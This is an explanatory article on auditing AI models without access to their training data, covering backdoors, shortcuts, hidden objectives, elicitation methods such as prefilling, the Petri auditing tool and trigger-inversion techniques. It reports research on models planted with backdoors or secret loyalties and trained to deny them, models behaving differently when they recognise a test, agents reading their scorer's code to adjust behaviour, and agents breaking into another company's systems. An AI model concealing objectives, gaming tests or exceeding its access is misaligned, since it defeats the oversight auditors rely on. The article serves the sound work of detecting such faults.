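# Auditing AI models without access to the training data

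## What auditors look for and what they are allowed to see

An AI audit is a structured evaluation of an AI model, or of how a company built it, against some standard of safety, fairness or reliability. A company auditing its own model can use everything it knows about it, but outsiders have less information. A regulator may only be able to send the model inputs and read its outputs. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses an external regulator who arrives after an incident as its standard example of an investigator with only this access. Outside researchers often have the same limits, according to *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026). An agency that buys a model from a vendor or downloads one from a public repository gets the model file and can examine its internals, but often has little or no view of the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*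 (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on sabotaged models, starts from the position of such a buyer.

The training data matters because some serious faults start there and barely affect a model's everyday behaviour. An auditor who can't see the data has to look for traces of those faults in the model.

### How a model comes out of its data

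A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose result depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Large language models have billions of them, and they are random before training. Training software feeds the network an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and computes the gradients, which show how to change each weight to reduce the error. The software then adjusts each weight slightly and moves on to the next example. After training, the developer can ship the weights without the data. The buyer then receives the cumulative effect of the data, but no record of which example had which effect.

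When the finished model processes an input, each layer produces intermediate numbers called activations. Unlike the weights, the activations change with each input.

Developers train language models in stages. In pretraining, a model is trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in an enormous body of text, mostly from the public web, which produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen dataset, for instance to make the model follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Many organisations fine-tune a base model that somebody else published. Reese and colleagues observed that fine-tuning changed the weights only a little, so an auditor who has the original model can subtract one set of weights from the other and study the difference. A trusted original is called a reference model. This comparison doesn't work between models trained from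 scratch, because they start from different random numbers.

### Three faults that pass ordinary tests

A shortcut is a feature that predicted the right answer in training but is not what the task is about. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a deliberately simple case, in which researchers filtered restaurant reviews so that every positive review mentioned ambiance and no negative one did. A model trained on these reviews to judge sentiment learned to predict "positive" whenever ambiance came up. Unfiltered data contains such coincidences too. Reese and colleagues give the example of a model that always associates cows with grassy backgrounds.

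*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), on robots that follow verbal instructions, gives a formal definition that explains why tests miss this. Let $T$ be the task in the instruction, $U$ the visual information the robot needs for it, $Z$ an irrelevant visual cue, and $A$ the action. In the training data, task and cue go together, so each carries information about the other ($I_{\text{train}}(T;Z) > 0$). A sound policy chooses $A$ from $U$ and $T$, while a shortcut policy, $\pi(A \mid U, Z)$, uses $Z$ in place of $T$. Test examples from the same source as the training data also pair task A with cue A and task B with cue B, so the two policies can act identically on them. The policies act differently only when a tester crosses the pairs and gives task A with cue B. To do that, the tester has to know what the cue is, and an auditor without the data doesn't.

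A model's uncertainty is a poor warning sign because a strong shortcut can make it highly confident in a wrong answer, as *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) points out. Large models use shortcuts too. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) tested 15 large vision-language models on 124 misleading correlations in questions about real images, and even the best models frequently relied on them.

A backdoor is a planted rule that makes a model misbehave when its input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, and behave normally otherwise. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained language models that wrote coherent text until a trigger phrase appeared, and gibberish after it. Backdoors can cause more serious harm. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted one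 that made an AI agent run an attacker's commands on the user's computer. Ordinary tests miss backdoors because the test questions do not contain the trigger, and the attacker has an incentive to choose a trigger that will never appear in them.

A hidden objective is a goal that a model pursues, that its developers did not intend, and that the model does not reveal when asked. The clearest examples come from test models, in which researchers deliberately plant a known fault to try out auditing methods. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes 56 test models, each with one of 14 behaviours, such as a secret geopolitical loyalty or opposition to AI regulation. All 56 were trained further not to confess their behaviour. Capability tests are unlikely to reveal a secret loyalty because it does not affect the answer to, say, an algebra question, and the model denies the loyalty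 when asked directly. Other behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary replies, but a reader may see many examples without recognising a pattern.

These faults are harder to separate in practice than their definitions suggest. TrojAI's researchers call shortcuts "natural Trojans" when an attacker could discover and exploit them like a planted trigger. They also found it hard to tell whether a network that keeps misclassifying one category was sabotaged or badly trained. The difference is in how the fault arose, which the weights do not record.

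### What the data would have shown

An auditor with the training data would have found the restaurant model's problem in minutes. Counting the reviews by sentiment and by whether they mention ambiance gives four groups, two of them empty. The AuditBench faults would be about as obvious to anyone who opened the training files, because some of the models learned their behaviour from 6,000 chat transcripts, half of which demonstrate it, and others from 40,000 documents describing it. A hidden objective that arose by accident might leave no such clear evidence in the data, particularly if it came from how training rewarded the model's answers rather than from any text.

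Backdoors are hard to find this way. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 poisoned documents to plant one, whatever the size of the model. For their largest model, with 13 billion weights, those documents held about 420,000 of 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%. An auditor reading random passages of the same length as the poisoned documents would need to read about 600,000, on average, to find a poisoned one. Reese and colleagues think it all but guaranteed that nobody can check every sample in a modern training set, so access to the data helps most when the auditor already suspects a particular trigger and can search for every document that contains it.

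Size is therefore one reason why audits exclude training data, but companies have stronger reasons to withhold it. In a lawsuit against a Californian disclosure law, the AI company xAI called its training datasets trade secrets, "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). The law asks only for a high-level summary. Training data may also include personal information, and disclosing its sources could expose companies to copyright lawsuits. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright lawsuit, as Wan, Klyman and colleagues note in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores AI companies on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though some criteria were revised and new companies were added. Training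 data was among the most opaque topics.

Even proposals for generous access would not give auditors the training data itself. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts disclosure into three tiers. The lowest covers information such as which topics and websites were excluded. The highest adds the dataset's composition, the methods used to collect and filter it, and "controlled querying", which lets an evaluator run queries on the data without receiving a copy.

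### The ladder of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) takes the terms black-, grey- and white-box from software testing and adds two new ones. Most later work on the subject builds on this paper.

| Access | What the auditor gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs, nothing more | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated searches that use only the outputs |
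| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next token | Searches guided by those probabilities |
| De facto white-box | Any computation on the model, without the ability to copy its weights | Searches guided by gradients, study of activations, fine-tuning |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients and fine-tuning without restriction | All of that, plus a copy of the weights |
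| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documents, internal test results, details of deployment | Checks on data and methods, and better-aimed tests |

The bottom row is a separate kind of access rather than a higher level, since an auditor could have every document about a model and no way to run it. An auditor could also have full white-box access but no data, training code or internal documents. This is weights-only access, which is what people usually have when they download a model from a public repository.

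Other writers define the access levels differently. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* counts the training data as part of white-box access, and uses "grey-box" for access to a customer's logs and prompts. Charnock and colleagues classify ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box access, while Casper and colleagues classify it as white-box. A "white-box audit" in a company's report can therefore mean an audit with or without access to the training data.

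Casper and colleagues argue for deeper access mainly because queries can reveal a failure but cannot, without further assumptions, rule one out, since there are far too many possible inputs to try. Suppose an auditor worries that a model panders to its user's politics. With queries alone, the auditor can collect conversations and look for pandering. With access to the activations, the numbers the model computes internally, the auditor can also test whether a classifier can use them to tell conservative users from liberal ones. If no classifier can, the model probably lacks the information it would need to pander. A weak classifier could miss that information, though, and Casper and colleagues concede that these methods are imperfect. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) found in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* that how much each level of access adds also varies with the kind of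 audit.

### Whom the auditor can believe

How useful the same access is depends on who might be deceiving whom. In the easiest case, the developer is honest and doesn't know about the fault. Documents, staff interviews and internal test results are then good evidence, and the auditor's job is to look where the developer did not think to look. Shortcuts that a model has learned are typically faults of this kind.

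A supplier may also have been compromised by a third party without knowing it. Someone may have planted text on web pages that the developer later collected, or infiltrated a contractor that writes fine-tuning data. Reese and colleagues describe another route, in which an attacker downloads a public model, adds a backdoor and uploads it again under a similar name. A company that builds on that model will sincerely assure the auditor that nothing is wrong, but its assurance is not evidence that the model is free of backdoors, and its reference model may carry the same one. But the company wants the fault found, so it can open its files and run any test the auditor proposes.

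A developer with something to hide can mislead an auditor because it controls what the auditor sees. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's behaviour on them without fixing the underlying flaw. Such a developer could also submit a model with fewer flaws than the one it sells, or a sample of the data with the problematic material removed. In these cases the auditor needs evidence that the developer cannot forge, and more access does not provide it if the developer still controls everything the auditor receives.

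Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) define four "AI Assurance Levels" in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Audits at the lower two levels can catch honest errors but are less likely to catch fraud. The upper two aim to address deliberate deception, but in January 2026 Brundage and colleagues judged neither feasible yet. At the lowest level, which they regard as the peak of existing practice, auditors get the company's attestations about how it trained the model. Auditors get subsets of the training data only from the second level up.

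### How to score a detector

A detector usually gives each model a score, with higher scores being more suspicious, and someone picks a threshold above which the score counts as an alarm. An alarm on a sound model is a false positive, and a faulty model that raises no alarm is a false negative. Lowering the threshold reduces false negatives but increases false positives.

AUROC summarises a detector's performance over all thresholds. It is the probability that the detector scores a randomly chosen faulty model higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0. TrojAI adopted AUROC as its main measure after cross-entropy worked poorly. Cross-entropy penalises confident mistakes very heavily, and teams whose detectors were often right spent their time adjusting how confident the outputs looked.

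Attack success rate, which often appears in the same tables, is the share of inputs containing the trigger on which the backdoor works, so it measures the backdoor's performance rather than the detector's.

AUROC does not depend on how common faulty models are, and for an auditor that is its weakness. Of the 19,264 models that the TrojAI evaluators trained, about half contained a backdoor. Nobody knows the share among models in actual use, but suppose an auditor screens 10,000 models of which 10 are backdoored. The detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones. It raises 9 true alarms. It also flags 1% of the 9,990 sound models, about 100. The chance that a flagged model really is backdoored is

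$$\frac{9}{9 + 99.9} \approx 8\%.$$

If 5,000 of the 10,000 models were backdoored, the same detector would raise 4,500 true alarms and 50 false ones, so 99% of its alarms would be correct. In the case where backdoors are rarer, the absence of an alarm still gives some information, because only 1 of the roughly 9,890 unflagged models is backdoored, compared with 1 in 1,000 before testing.

For even half of its alarms to be genuine at that base rate, the detector could flag at most about 0.09% of sound models. Experiments of the usual size are too small to confirm a rate that low. TrojAI's largest test set held 504 models. If half were sound, a detector with three times that false positive rate would still have an even chance of flagging none of the sound ones. Running a second test on the flagged models helps only if it makes its mistakes on different models, which is doubtful. False positives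 were a problem throughout TrojAI and often came from ordinary misclassification, which could also cause false positives in another test of the model's behaviour.

This arithmetic can't be done for hidden objectives, because the false-positive rate is unknown. Sheshadri and colleagues count an audit as a success if one of ten guesses names the planted behaviour. All 56 of their models have a planted behaviour, so the success rate doesn't measure how often the same auditor would accuse a sound model.

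## Questioning a model from the outside

The simplest black-box method is to ask the model about the fault. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, asked their test models whom they were secretly loyal to, when the loyalty took effect and how they acted on it. Asking takes almost no effort, but a model trained not to confess will deny everything, and a model with nothing to confess may invent something. Lamerton and Roger therefore counted an answer only if it correctly gave the person, the circumstances and the behaviour. Across all their methods, an AI judge applying this rule flagged 106 answers, and the researchers confirmed 71 of them by hand. They could check because they had planted the loyalty themselves. An auditor of a real model doesn't know the right answer in advance and can't easily tell an invented confession from a true one.

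### Getting around the assistant

Other manual methods exploit the fact that a chat model is still a program that continues text. The software around it lays out the conversation like a script, with markers showing where the user's turn ends and the assistant's begins, and the model writes the assistant's lines. Training a model to keep a secret may mainly affect those lines, so auditors try to get the model to write other kinds of text.

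In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the assistant's answer and the model continues from there. Lamerton and Roger used openings that stopped just before the crucial name, such as "My loyalty is to". In a variant, the auditor's opening starts a private planning section, where the model might write things it would leave out of its answer.

The auditor can also stop the script where the user is about to speak and let the model write that line. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) tried this on a test model whose hidden objective was to exploit quirks in the software that scores answers during training. For example, the model added pointless decimal places to numbers. Early in training, it wrote a line in which the user complained about the decimals and suspected that training had caused them.

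In raw text completion, the auditor does without the chat format and has the model continue the beginning of an ordinary document. Sheshadri and colleagues used a passage about an assistant that kept putting chocolate in recipes. The passage stopped just before giving the cause. Before the researchers trained the model to conceal its objective, its continuations often gave the scoring software as the cause. The investigator agents in AuditBench also have a tool for raw text completion.

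After that training, both methods failed almost completely in 100 attempts each. Marks and colleagues, who built the original version of this test model, had more success with theirs, which revealed something in 1.2% of the user turns it wrote and 11.4% of the text completions. The two models differ in several ways, so the comparison can't show why the methods worked on one and not the other, but it is a reason not to assume that a method that works on one test model will work on another.

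### What a public interface permits

Researchers call all these methods black-box because they use only the text that goes into a model and the text that comes out. Most of them still require control over the model's full input, and companies increasingly keep that control to themselves.

| Method | What the auditor supplies | Possible through a public interface? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | The user's message | Yes |
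| Prefilling | The user's message and the start of the answer | Only for some models |
| Model writes the user's turn | The script up to the point where the user speaks | Normally not |
| Raw text completion | The start of any text | Normally not |
| Automated auditing | Instructions to another model, which writes the messages | Yes, but without prefilling where the interface rejects it |

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* states that both models return an error when a customer tries to prefill an answer. By default, they also return an error if the customer changes earlier parts of a conversation and then sends the model's reasoning back with it. An auditor can still rewrite the conversation, but must omit the reasoning that followed the change. OpenAI is also phasing out raw text completion. In 2023 it labelled its completion interface "legacy" and said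 it had no plans to release new models on it publicly. OpenAI's *Deprecations* scheduled the remaining completion models for shutdown in September and October 2026.

None of this affects an auditor who has the model file, because anyone running the model can feed it any text. Lamerton and Roger worked with open-weight models, as did Sheshadri and colleagues. Their "black-box" auditors therefore had more freedom than a regulator querying a closed model through its customer interface.

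### Automated auditing with Petri

Writing scenarios by hand is slow, so auditors increasingly have another model write them. The best-known tool is Petri, which Anthropic released as open-source software in October 2025. A researcher starts with a seed instruction, a plain-language description of what to investigate. An auditor model uses it to plan a scenario, then plays every part except the target, which is the model under test. It writes the target's standing instructions, speaks as the user, invents software tools and makes up the results when the target uses them. If one approach doesn't work, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try another. A judge model then scores the transcripts for qualities such as deception, and people read the worst ones.

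Petri works well for controlled comparisons. In one set of scenarios, Anthropic placed models in fictional companies, gave them routine work and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the documents. Some models tried to report it without being asked. By changing one detail at a time, Anthropic found that models did this more often when their instructions gave them more freedom to act and when the company's leaders were complicit. Some also tried to report plainly harmless conduct, such as dumping clean water into the ocean.

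Petri's first trial covered 14 models and 111 seed instructions, and Anthropic ran all of it over a public interface. *Petri 2.0* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that by January 2026 there were 181 seeds, and that two auditor models each ran all of them on every target, producing 362 transcripts per target. Petri has since become less dependent on Anthropic, whose models it often tests. *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* (Mitchell, 2026) reported in May that a nonprofit had taken over Petri's development.

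Anthropic warned at the outset that 111 scenarios were too few to explore many unusual behaviours, and that using AI models as auditors limited what the tests could find. The auditor's own training is part of that limit. When asked to play a malicious user, existing auditor models either refuse or fail to draw out the harmful behaviour, according to *ANCHOR* (2026), so the target looks safer than it is.

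### How many queries a rare fault takes

Let $p$ be the share of the auditor's inputs that trigger the fault. A single query misses it with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent queries all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance of finding it at least once is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

Setting this to 95% and solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p},$$

because $\ln 0.05$ is about $-3$ and, for small $p$, $\ln(1-p)$ is about $-p$.

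If one input in a thousand triggers the fault, the auditor needs about 3,000 queries. If one in a million does, the auditor needs about 3 million queries, and 3,000 would have only a 0.3% chance of finding the fault. Claude Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, so a query with 500 tokens each way costs 2.4 cents. At that price, 3,000 queries cost $72 and 3 million cost $72,000, which an auditor may be able to afford.

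Somebody also has to recognise the fault among the answers. On average, 3 million queries would produce three instances of a one-in-a-million fault. A judge that wrongly flagged one sound answer in a thousand would add about 3,000 false alarms. The judge may make far fewer mistakes if the fault is blatant, such as a burst of gibberish, but a slightly biased recommendation is much harder to pick out.

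Rare behaviours take more computing to find, as Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*. They studied an incident in July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They identified four kinds of misbehaviour behind the incident and gave a Petri-based auditor a general description of each. The auditor elicited all four from a publicly available model, but the rarest took most of the computing. The researchers then added an agent that read each batch of audits and suggested ideas for the next. This cut the computing needed for an 80% chance of producing the rarest behaviour by a factor of 2.2.

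If the auditor uses earlier results to choose new queries, the queries are not independent and the formula no longer applies exactly. This approach helps most when the auditor can tell from a failed attempt how to improve the next one. It may not help with a backdoor that has an arbitrary trigger, because an input that nearly matches the trigger can produce the same normal answer as one that is nothing like it.

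By the same formula, an auditor who finds no fault in $n$ independent queries can be 95% confident that $p$ is below about $3/n$. But $p$ depends on the auditor's inputs as well as on the model. In a hand-built version of their test, Slocum and colleagues added one sentence to the models' instructions, saying that the models had been trained to collaborate with other agents. The models then showed the rarest of the four behaviours, asking other agents for help, far more often. An estimate based only on the original instructions, though accurate for them, would have been poor for the new ones.

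A model with a backdoor can answer a million ordinary questions normally and still misbehave whenever an attacker enters the trigger. Those answers show only that ordinary questions rarely set off a fault. Auditors are also unlikely to find the trigger by testing random text. If it is a sequence of three particular tokens and the model has a vocabulary of 50,000, three random tokens will match it on average once in 125 trillion attempts.

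### A loyalty that the auditors missed

Lamerton and Roger's test models were three versions of Qwen-2.5, an open-weight model, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. All three secretly favoured one politician. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would help this politician, the model encouraged the user, even towards violence. In other conversations it behaved like an ordinary assistant. When the researchers wrote new conversations that met the conditions, the loyalty appeared in about 70% of them. When they substituted a different politician, it appeared in at most 1%.

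The researchers then audited the models as if they themselves knew less. They used five static methods, in which the prompts are written in advance: direct questions, the two kinds of prefilling, raw text completion and having the model write the user's turns. They also varied what the auditor knew beforehand.

| What the auditor knew | Detection rate, by method and model size |
|---|---|
| Models can have hidden objectives | 0% |
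| Models can have secret loyalties | 0% |
| The same, and when this loyalty takes effect | 0% |
| Models can have secret loyalties, and whom this one favours | 0–17% |
| Both whom it favours and when it takes effect | 0–33% |

Each rate comes from 30 answers, so a result of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to 11%. Pooling the five methods gives 150 answers for each model and level of knowledge and lowers that limit to about 2%. Both limits are somewhat too low, because each set of 30 answers came from only ten different prompts, each used three times.

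Knowing when the loyalty took effect did not help, presumably because it shows only when a user with extreme views favours the politician the model is loyal to. Once the auditors knew the politician's name, the plain question did best on average, with rates of 10% to 17% for the three models. The more elaborate ways of getting around the assistant added little.

Petri did no better when the auditor didn't know both the politician and the conditions. Lamerton and Roger ran 20 Petri audits for each model at each level of knowledge. Without full knowledge, the judges' scores for the disloyal models were largely indistinguishable from those for untouched versions of Qwen. With it, the researchers found the behaviour in 40% to 50% of the transcripts. But they also found replies that looked loyal in 70% of the transcripts from the smallest untouched model, which would help almost anyone if pressed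 hard enough. An auditor with no baseline for comparison would have wrongly concluded that this model had a secret loyalty.

A specific suspicion is easier to test. Lamerton and Roger repeated the fully informed Petri audit of the 7-billion-weight model with four other politicians in place of the real one. The real one stood out on three of the judge's four scores. In principle, an auditor could try every plausible name with every plausible condition. With 100 names, 50 conditions and 20 audits per combination, that would take 100,000 audits, and the list might still omit the right name.

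Access to the training data made the search much easier. The researchers trained three more versions of the model, mixing the harmful examples into ordinary conversations at 12.5%, 6.25% or 3.125% of the total. They drew 100 random conversations from each dataset and asked a small commercial model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to rate how concerning each one was as training data, without giving it any information about politicians or loyalties. Harmful examples made up five of the seven conversations with the highest rating in the first dataset, three of five in the second and one of three in the third. For these three models, the static methods detected the loyalty in at most 3% of answers, even when the auditor knew the politician's name.

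These numbers are small, and the monitor probably missed many harmful examples, since 100 conversations from the first dataset should contain about 12. Missing some matters less here than in other tests, because a single alarming conversation is enough to start an investigation. A more serious limitation is that the harmful examples were plentiful and openly alarming. Souly and colleagues planted a backdoor in their largest model using a share of poisoned data nearly 20,000 times smaller than the lowest share here, and a sample of 100 conversations would almost certainly miss it. Lamerton and Roger also acknowledge that an attacker could write training data that looks harmless to a monitor.

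### Measuring averages

Queries work much better for properties that affect a large share of answers. Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a lender's model approves one group of applicants more often than another. If $f(x)$ is 1 when the model approves applicant $x$ and 0 when it refuses, and $A$ marks the applicant's group, the gap is

$$\Delta = \left|\,\mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid A=1] - \mathbb{E}[f(x)\mid A=0]\,\right|,$$

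the difference between the two approval rates. Statisticians call it the demographic parity gap. Every query contributes to the estimate, whatever the answer. With $n$ randomly chosen applicants from each group, the 95% margin of error is at most about $1.96\sqrt{1/(2n)}$, so 770 applicants per group are enough to measure the gap to within five percentage points. The number is the same for a model with a thousand weights or a trillion.

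An auditor who chooses queries well may need far fewer of them. Suppose the lender's model approves everyone above a certain income, and the cut-off may differ between the groups. Most random applicants have incomes far from the cut-off, so their results add little. The auditor can instead ask about an income in the middle of the range, see which half contains the cut-off, and repeat the process within that half. Ten queries per group locate the cut-off to within a thousandth of the range. The auditor can then calculate each group's approval rate from data on actual applicants' incomes. Tom Yan and Chicheng Zhang's *Active Fairness Auditing* (2022) presents more general algorithms for choosing queries. The reduction in queries depends on the auditor being right about what kind of rule the model follows, which is a reasonable assumption for a simple scoring model but a doubtful one for a large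 language model.

Seeing inside the model adds comparatively little to this kind of audit. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers with gaps of different sizes, then trained neural networks to estimate the gaps using 4 to 100 queries. More queries and a larger estimating network improved the estimates more than access to the classifiers' internal layers did. Access mattered more for detecting lies by language models. The classifiers used only five input features each, so the result about gaps may not carry over to larger systems, but it makes statistical sense because an auditor can estimate an average over outputs directly from the outputs. That average reveals almost nothing about a backdoor, because a rule that affects one applicant in a million leaves both approval rates practically unchanged.

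### Models that recognise a test

Both kinds of audit rely on the model behaving as it would in ordinary use. A developer can alter the answers during an audit, but a model may also behave differently on its own if it recognises the test. Suppose a model misbehaves in one conversation in a thousand, but recognises 95% of test conversations and behaves well in all of those. The fault then appears in one test conversation in 20,000, so the auditor needs about 60,000 queries instead of 3,000 to have the same chance of seeing it. If the model recognises every test, extra queries won't reveal the fault.

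Many capable models recognise tests. When Anthropic compared models with Petri in October 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest overall score for misaligned behaviour, but Anthropic cautioned that the model's tendency to speculate about being tested complicated the comparison. Three months later, Anthropic tried to make the scenarios more believable by rewriting the seed instructions and adding a classifier that made the auditor redo implausible messages. Together, these changes reduced the rate at which Claude models mentioned a test by a median of 47.3%. Anthropic had no firm evidence on how often models recognised a test without mentioning it. The more realistic scenarios also made opportunities for misconduct harder to spot, and some models missed them.

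In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) showed a judge model two transcripts, one from a Petri audit and one from real use, and asked it to identify the audit. This measure of realism does not depend on what the target writes about its situation. If the two transcripts were indistinguishable, the judge would be wrong half the time. It was wrong in 4.6% of comparisons for ordinary Petri audits of coding tasks. When the auditor could use real system prompts, tool definitions and code, the error rate rose to 32.8%.

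Adding real materials did little to disguise an audit when the scenario was implausible. In one scenario, the target learned that it was about to be shut down and could prevent it, and the judge was almost never wrong, even with the real materials. Rewriting the scenario raised the judge's error rate to 15%, and adding the materials raised it to 19.3%. The judge had an advantage over a target because it knew that one of the two transcripts was an audit and could compare them. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.5 to rate single transcripts, it sometimes classified genuine conversations as tests. A model's suspicion therefore does not prove that it can tell an audit from a genuine conversation, although suspicion may still change its behaviour.

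It is less clear how much behaviour changes in practice. Kissane and colleagues found no significant difference in how often Sonnet 4.5 cheated on the coding tasks when the audits became more realistic. Slocum and colleagues found that their targets frequently suspected a test and misbehaved anyway. Most often the targets thought they were being tested on whether they would make up data. Some thought the test was about their abilities, which may have encouraged them to try forbidden routes to a solution. In one of the four scenarios, some agents obtained the code that scored them and adjusted their behaviour to match it, so the researchers had to exclude those runs.

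Dish, an add-on to Petri, tries to remove the artificial surroundings by running the target inside the software of a real coding product. Meridian Labs' *How Dish Differs from Petri* explains that the auditor can no longer write the system prompt or invent tools, because the product supplies its own, and can no longer use prefilling. The auditor still makes up the results of most tool calls, which could make the target suspicious.

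## Reconstructing hidden triggers from the model itself

A query exposes a backdoor only if it contains the trigger, and an auditor without the training data doesn't know the trigger. But the model responds to the trigger, so its weights must hold enough information to recognise it. Trigger inversion tries to exploit this by optimising or ranking candidate inputs until one changes the model's behaviour in a suspicious way. Most versions need white-box access, though a few need only the probabilities the model assigns to possible outputs.

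### The smallest change that fools an image classifier

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) introduced the method that most later work builds on. It applies to classifiers that sort images into a fixed list of classes. Suppose a traffic-sign classifier has a backdoor that makes it label any sign with a small white square in the corner as a speed limit. An attacker might have to repaint much of a stop sign before a classifier without the backdoor mistook it for a speed limit. In the backdoored classifier, adding the square is enough, and the same square works on every other sign too.

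Let $\delta_i$ be the size of the smallest change that sends every image to class $i$. If a trigger $T$ sends images to class $t$, then $\delta_t$ can't be larger than the trigger, and an attacker who wants to avoid notice will keep the trigger small:

$$\delta_t \le |T| \ll \min_{i \ne t} \delta_i.$$

To estimate $\delta_i$, the auditor searches for a mask $m$, which sets how strongly each pixel changes, and a pattern $\Delta$, which sets the new colours. The altered image is $x' = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot \Delta$, where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel, and the search minimises

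$$\sum_x \ell\big(f(x'), i\big) + \lambda |m|.$$

The first term is small when the classifier $f$ puts the altered images in class $i$. The second is the total size of the mask, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The procedure resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the gradients are used to adjust the mask and pattern.

The auditor repeats this for every class and checks whether one of the resulting sizes $s_1, \dots, s_N$ is abnormally small. With $\tilde{s}$ as the median size, the test is

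$$\text{anomaly index} = \frac{|\min_i s_i - \tilde{s}|}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}}, \qquad \text{MAD} = \operatorname{median}_i |s_i - \tilde{s}|.$$

MAD, the median absolute deviation, measures spread, and one extreme value hardly changes it. The constant makes it comparable to a standard deviation. If the median change is 100 pixels, the MAD is 10, and the smallest change is 16 pixels, the index is 84/14.8, or about 5.7. An index above 2 counts as an alarm.

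An index above 2 does not establish that a model is more than 95% likely to be backdoored, although *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures* (2022) makes that claim. If the trigger sizes in a sound model had a normal distribution, about 2.3% of them would fall that far below the median, so a sound classifier with 43 classes would have roughly a 63% chance of being flagged. The probability of a backdoor also depends on how common backdoors are. The cut-off is a rule of thumb, and an auditor should check it on models known to be sound.

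In some models without a backdoor, a small change to an image can move it into another class because the two classes differ in only a few features. Reese and colleagues describe Ex-Ray, a filter for such cases. It finds the internal features that separate the two classes in clean images and discounts a reconstructed trigger that only swaps those features. Adding it to Neural Cleanse improved accuracy by 25%.

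Running a separate search for each class is also slow. On TrojAI's object detectors, which locate and label several objects in one image, existing scanners took about 50 hours per model. The programme allowed ten minutes, and a scanner that dropped unpromising searches early finished in a few hundred seconds.

The assumption that the trigger is small and static is also a problem, because a photographic filter can serve as a trigger while changing every pixel. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2022) found in *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* that earlier inversion methods missed such triggers. Their alternative adds constraints on the model's internal features, and Reese and colleagues report its detection accuracy as 93%.

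### Doing without real images

Neural Cleanse needs a set of correctly labelled images. An auditor can photograph traffic signs, but may have no pictures of the people that a face-recognition model recognises. *DeepInspect* (Chen, Fu and colleagues) therefore generates substitutes from the model itself. For each class $t$, it adjusts an artificial image $x$ to minimise $1 - f_t(x)$, where $f_t(x)$ is the probability that the model gives to that class. The model must confidently put the image in class $t$, even if a person wouldn't recognise anything in it.

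Chen and colleagues then trained a second network, a generator, to produce a candidate trigger for any class they named. The training rewarded triggers that made the classifier assign the artificial images to that class and penalised triggers above a set size. They applied an outlier test like the one in Neural Cleanse to the trigger sizes. The test flagged all five backdoored classifiers, which had between 10 and 2,622 classes, and none of the sound ones. If the sizes had been normally distributed, the largest sound model should have had about 60 outlying classes, so they evidently followed some other distribution.

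Chen and colleagues call their method black-box. It uses the model's confidence scores, so in the terms used here it needs grey-box access.

Random noise is an even easier substitute to obtain. A trigger that overrides everything else in an image should also override noise, so the auditor can run the same search on noise images. But a classifier may already put most noise in one class, and that class would look suspicious because the images need almost no change to reach it.

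In *Universal Litmus Patterns*, Kolouri, Saha and colleagues (2020) used many clean and backdoored networks to create a few synthetic images that the two kinds of network respond to differently. The auditor feeds these images to a new network and uses its outputs to classify it as clean or backdoored, without running a new search for each network. Synthetic images can also help to find shortcuts that nobody planted.

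### Why text is harder

A search can make a pixel slightly brighter and check whether that helps, but it can't change one token into another in small steps. Language models convert each token into a list of numbers, called an embedding, which a search can adjust smoothly. However, the search tends to end at values that don't match any token.

Two methods for text classifiers, PICCOLO and DBS, work around this by treating each unknown word or token of the trigger as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary. DBS starts with a loose mixture and gradually forces the weight onto a single token, because forcing it from the start would leave the search stuck on tokens that have little effect. Much as with images, the objective is to find text that, when added to ordinary inputs, makes the classifier assign them to the target class.

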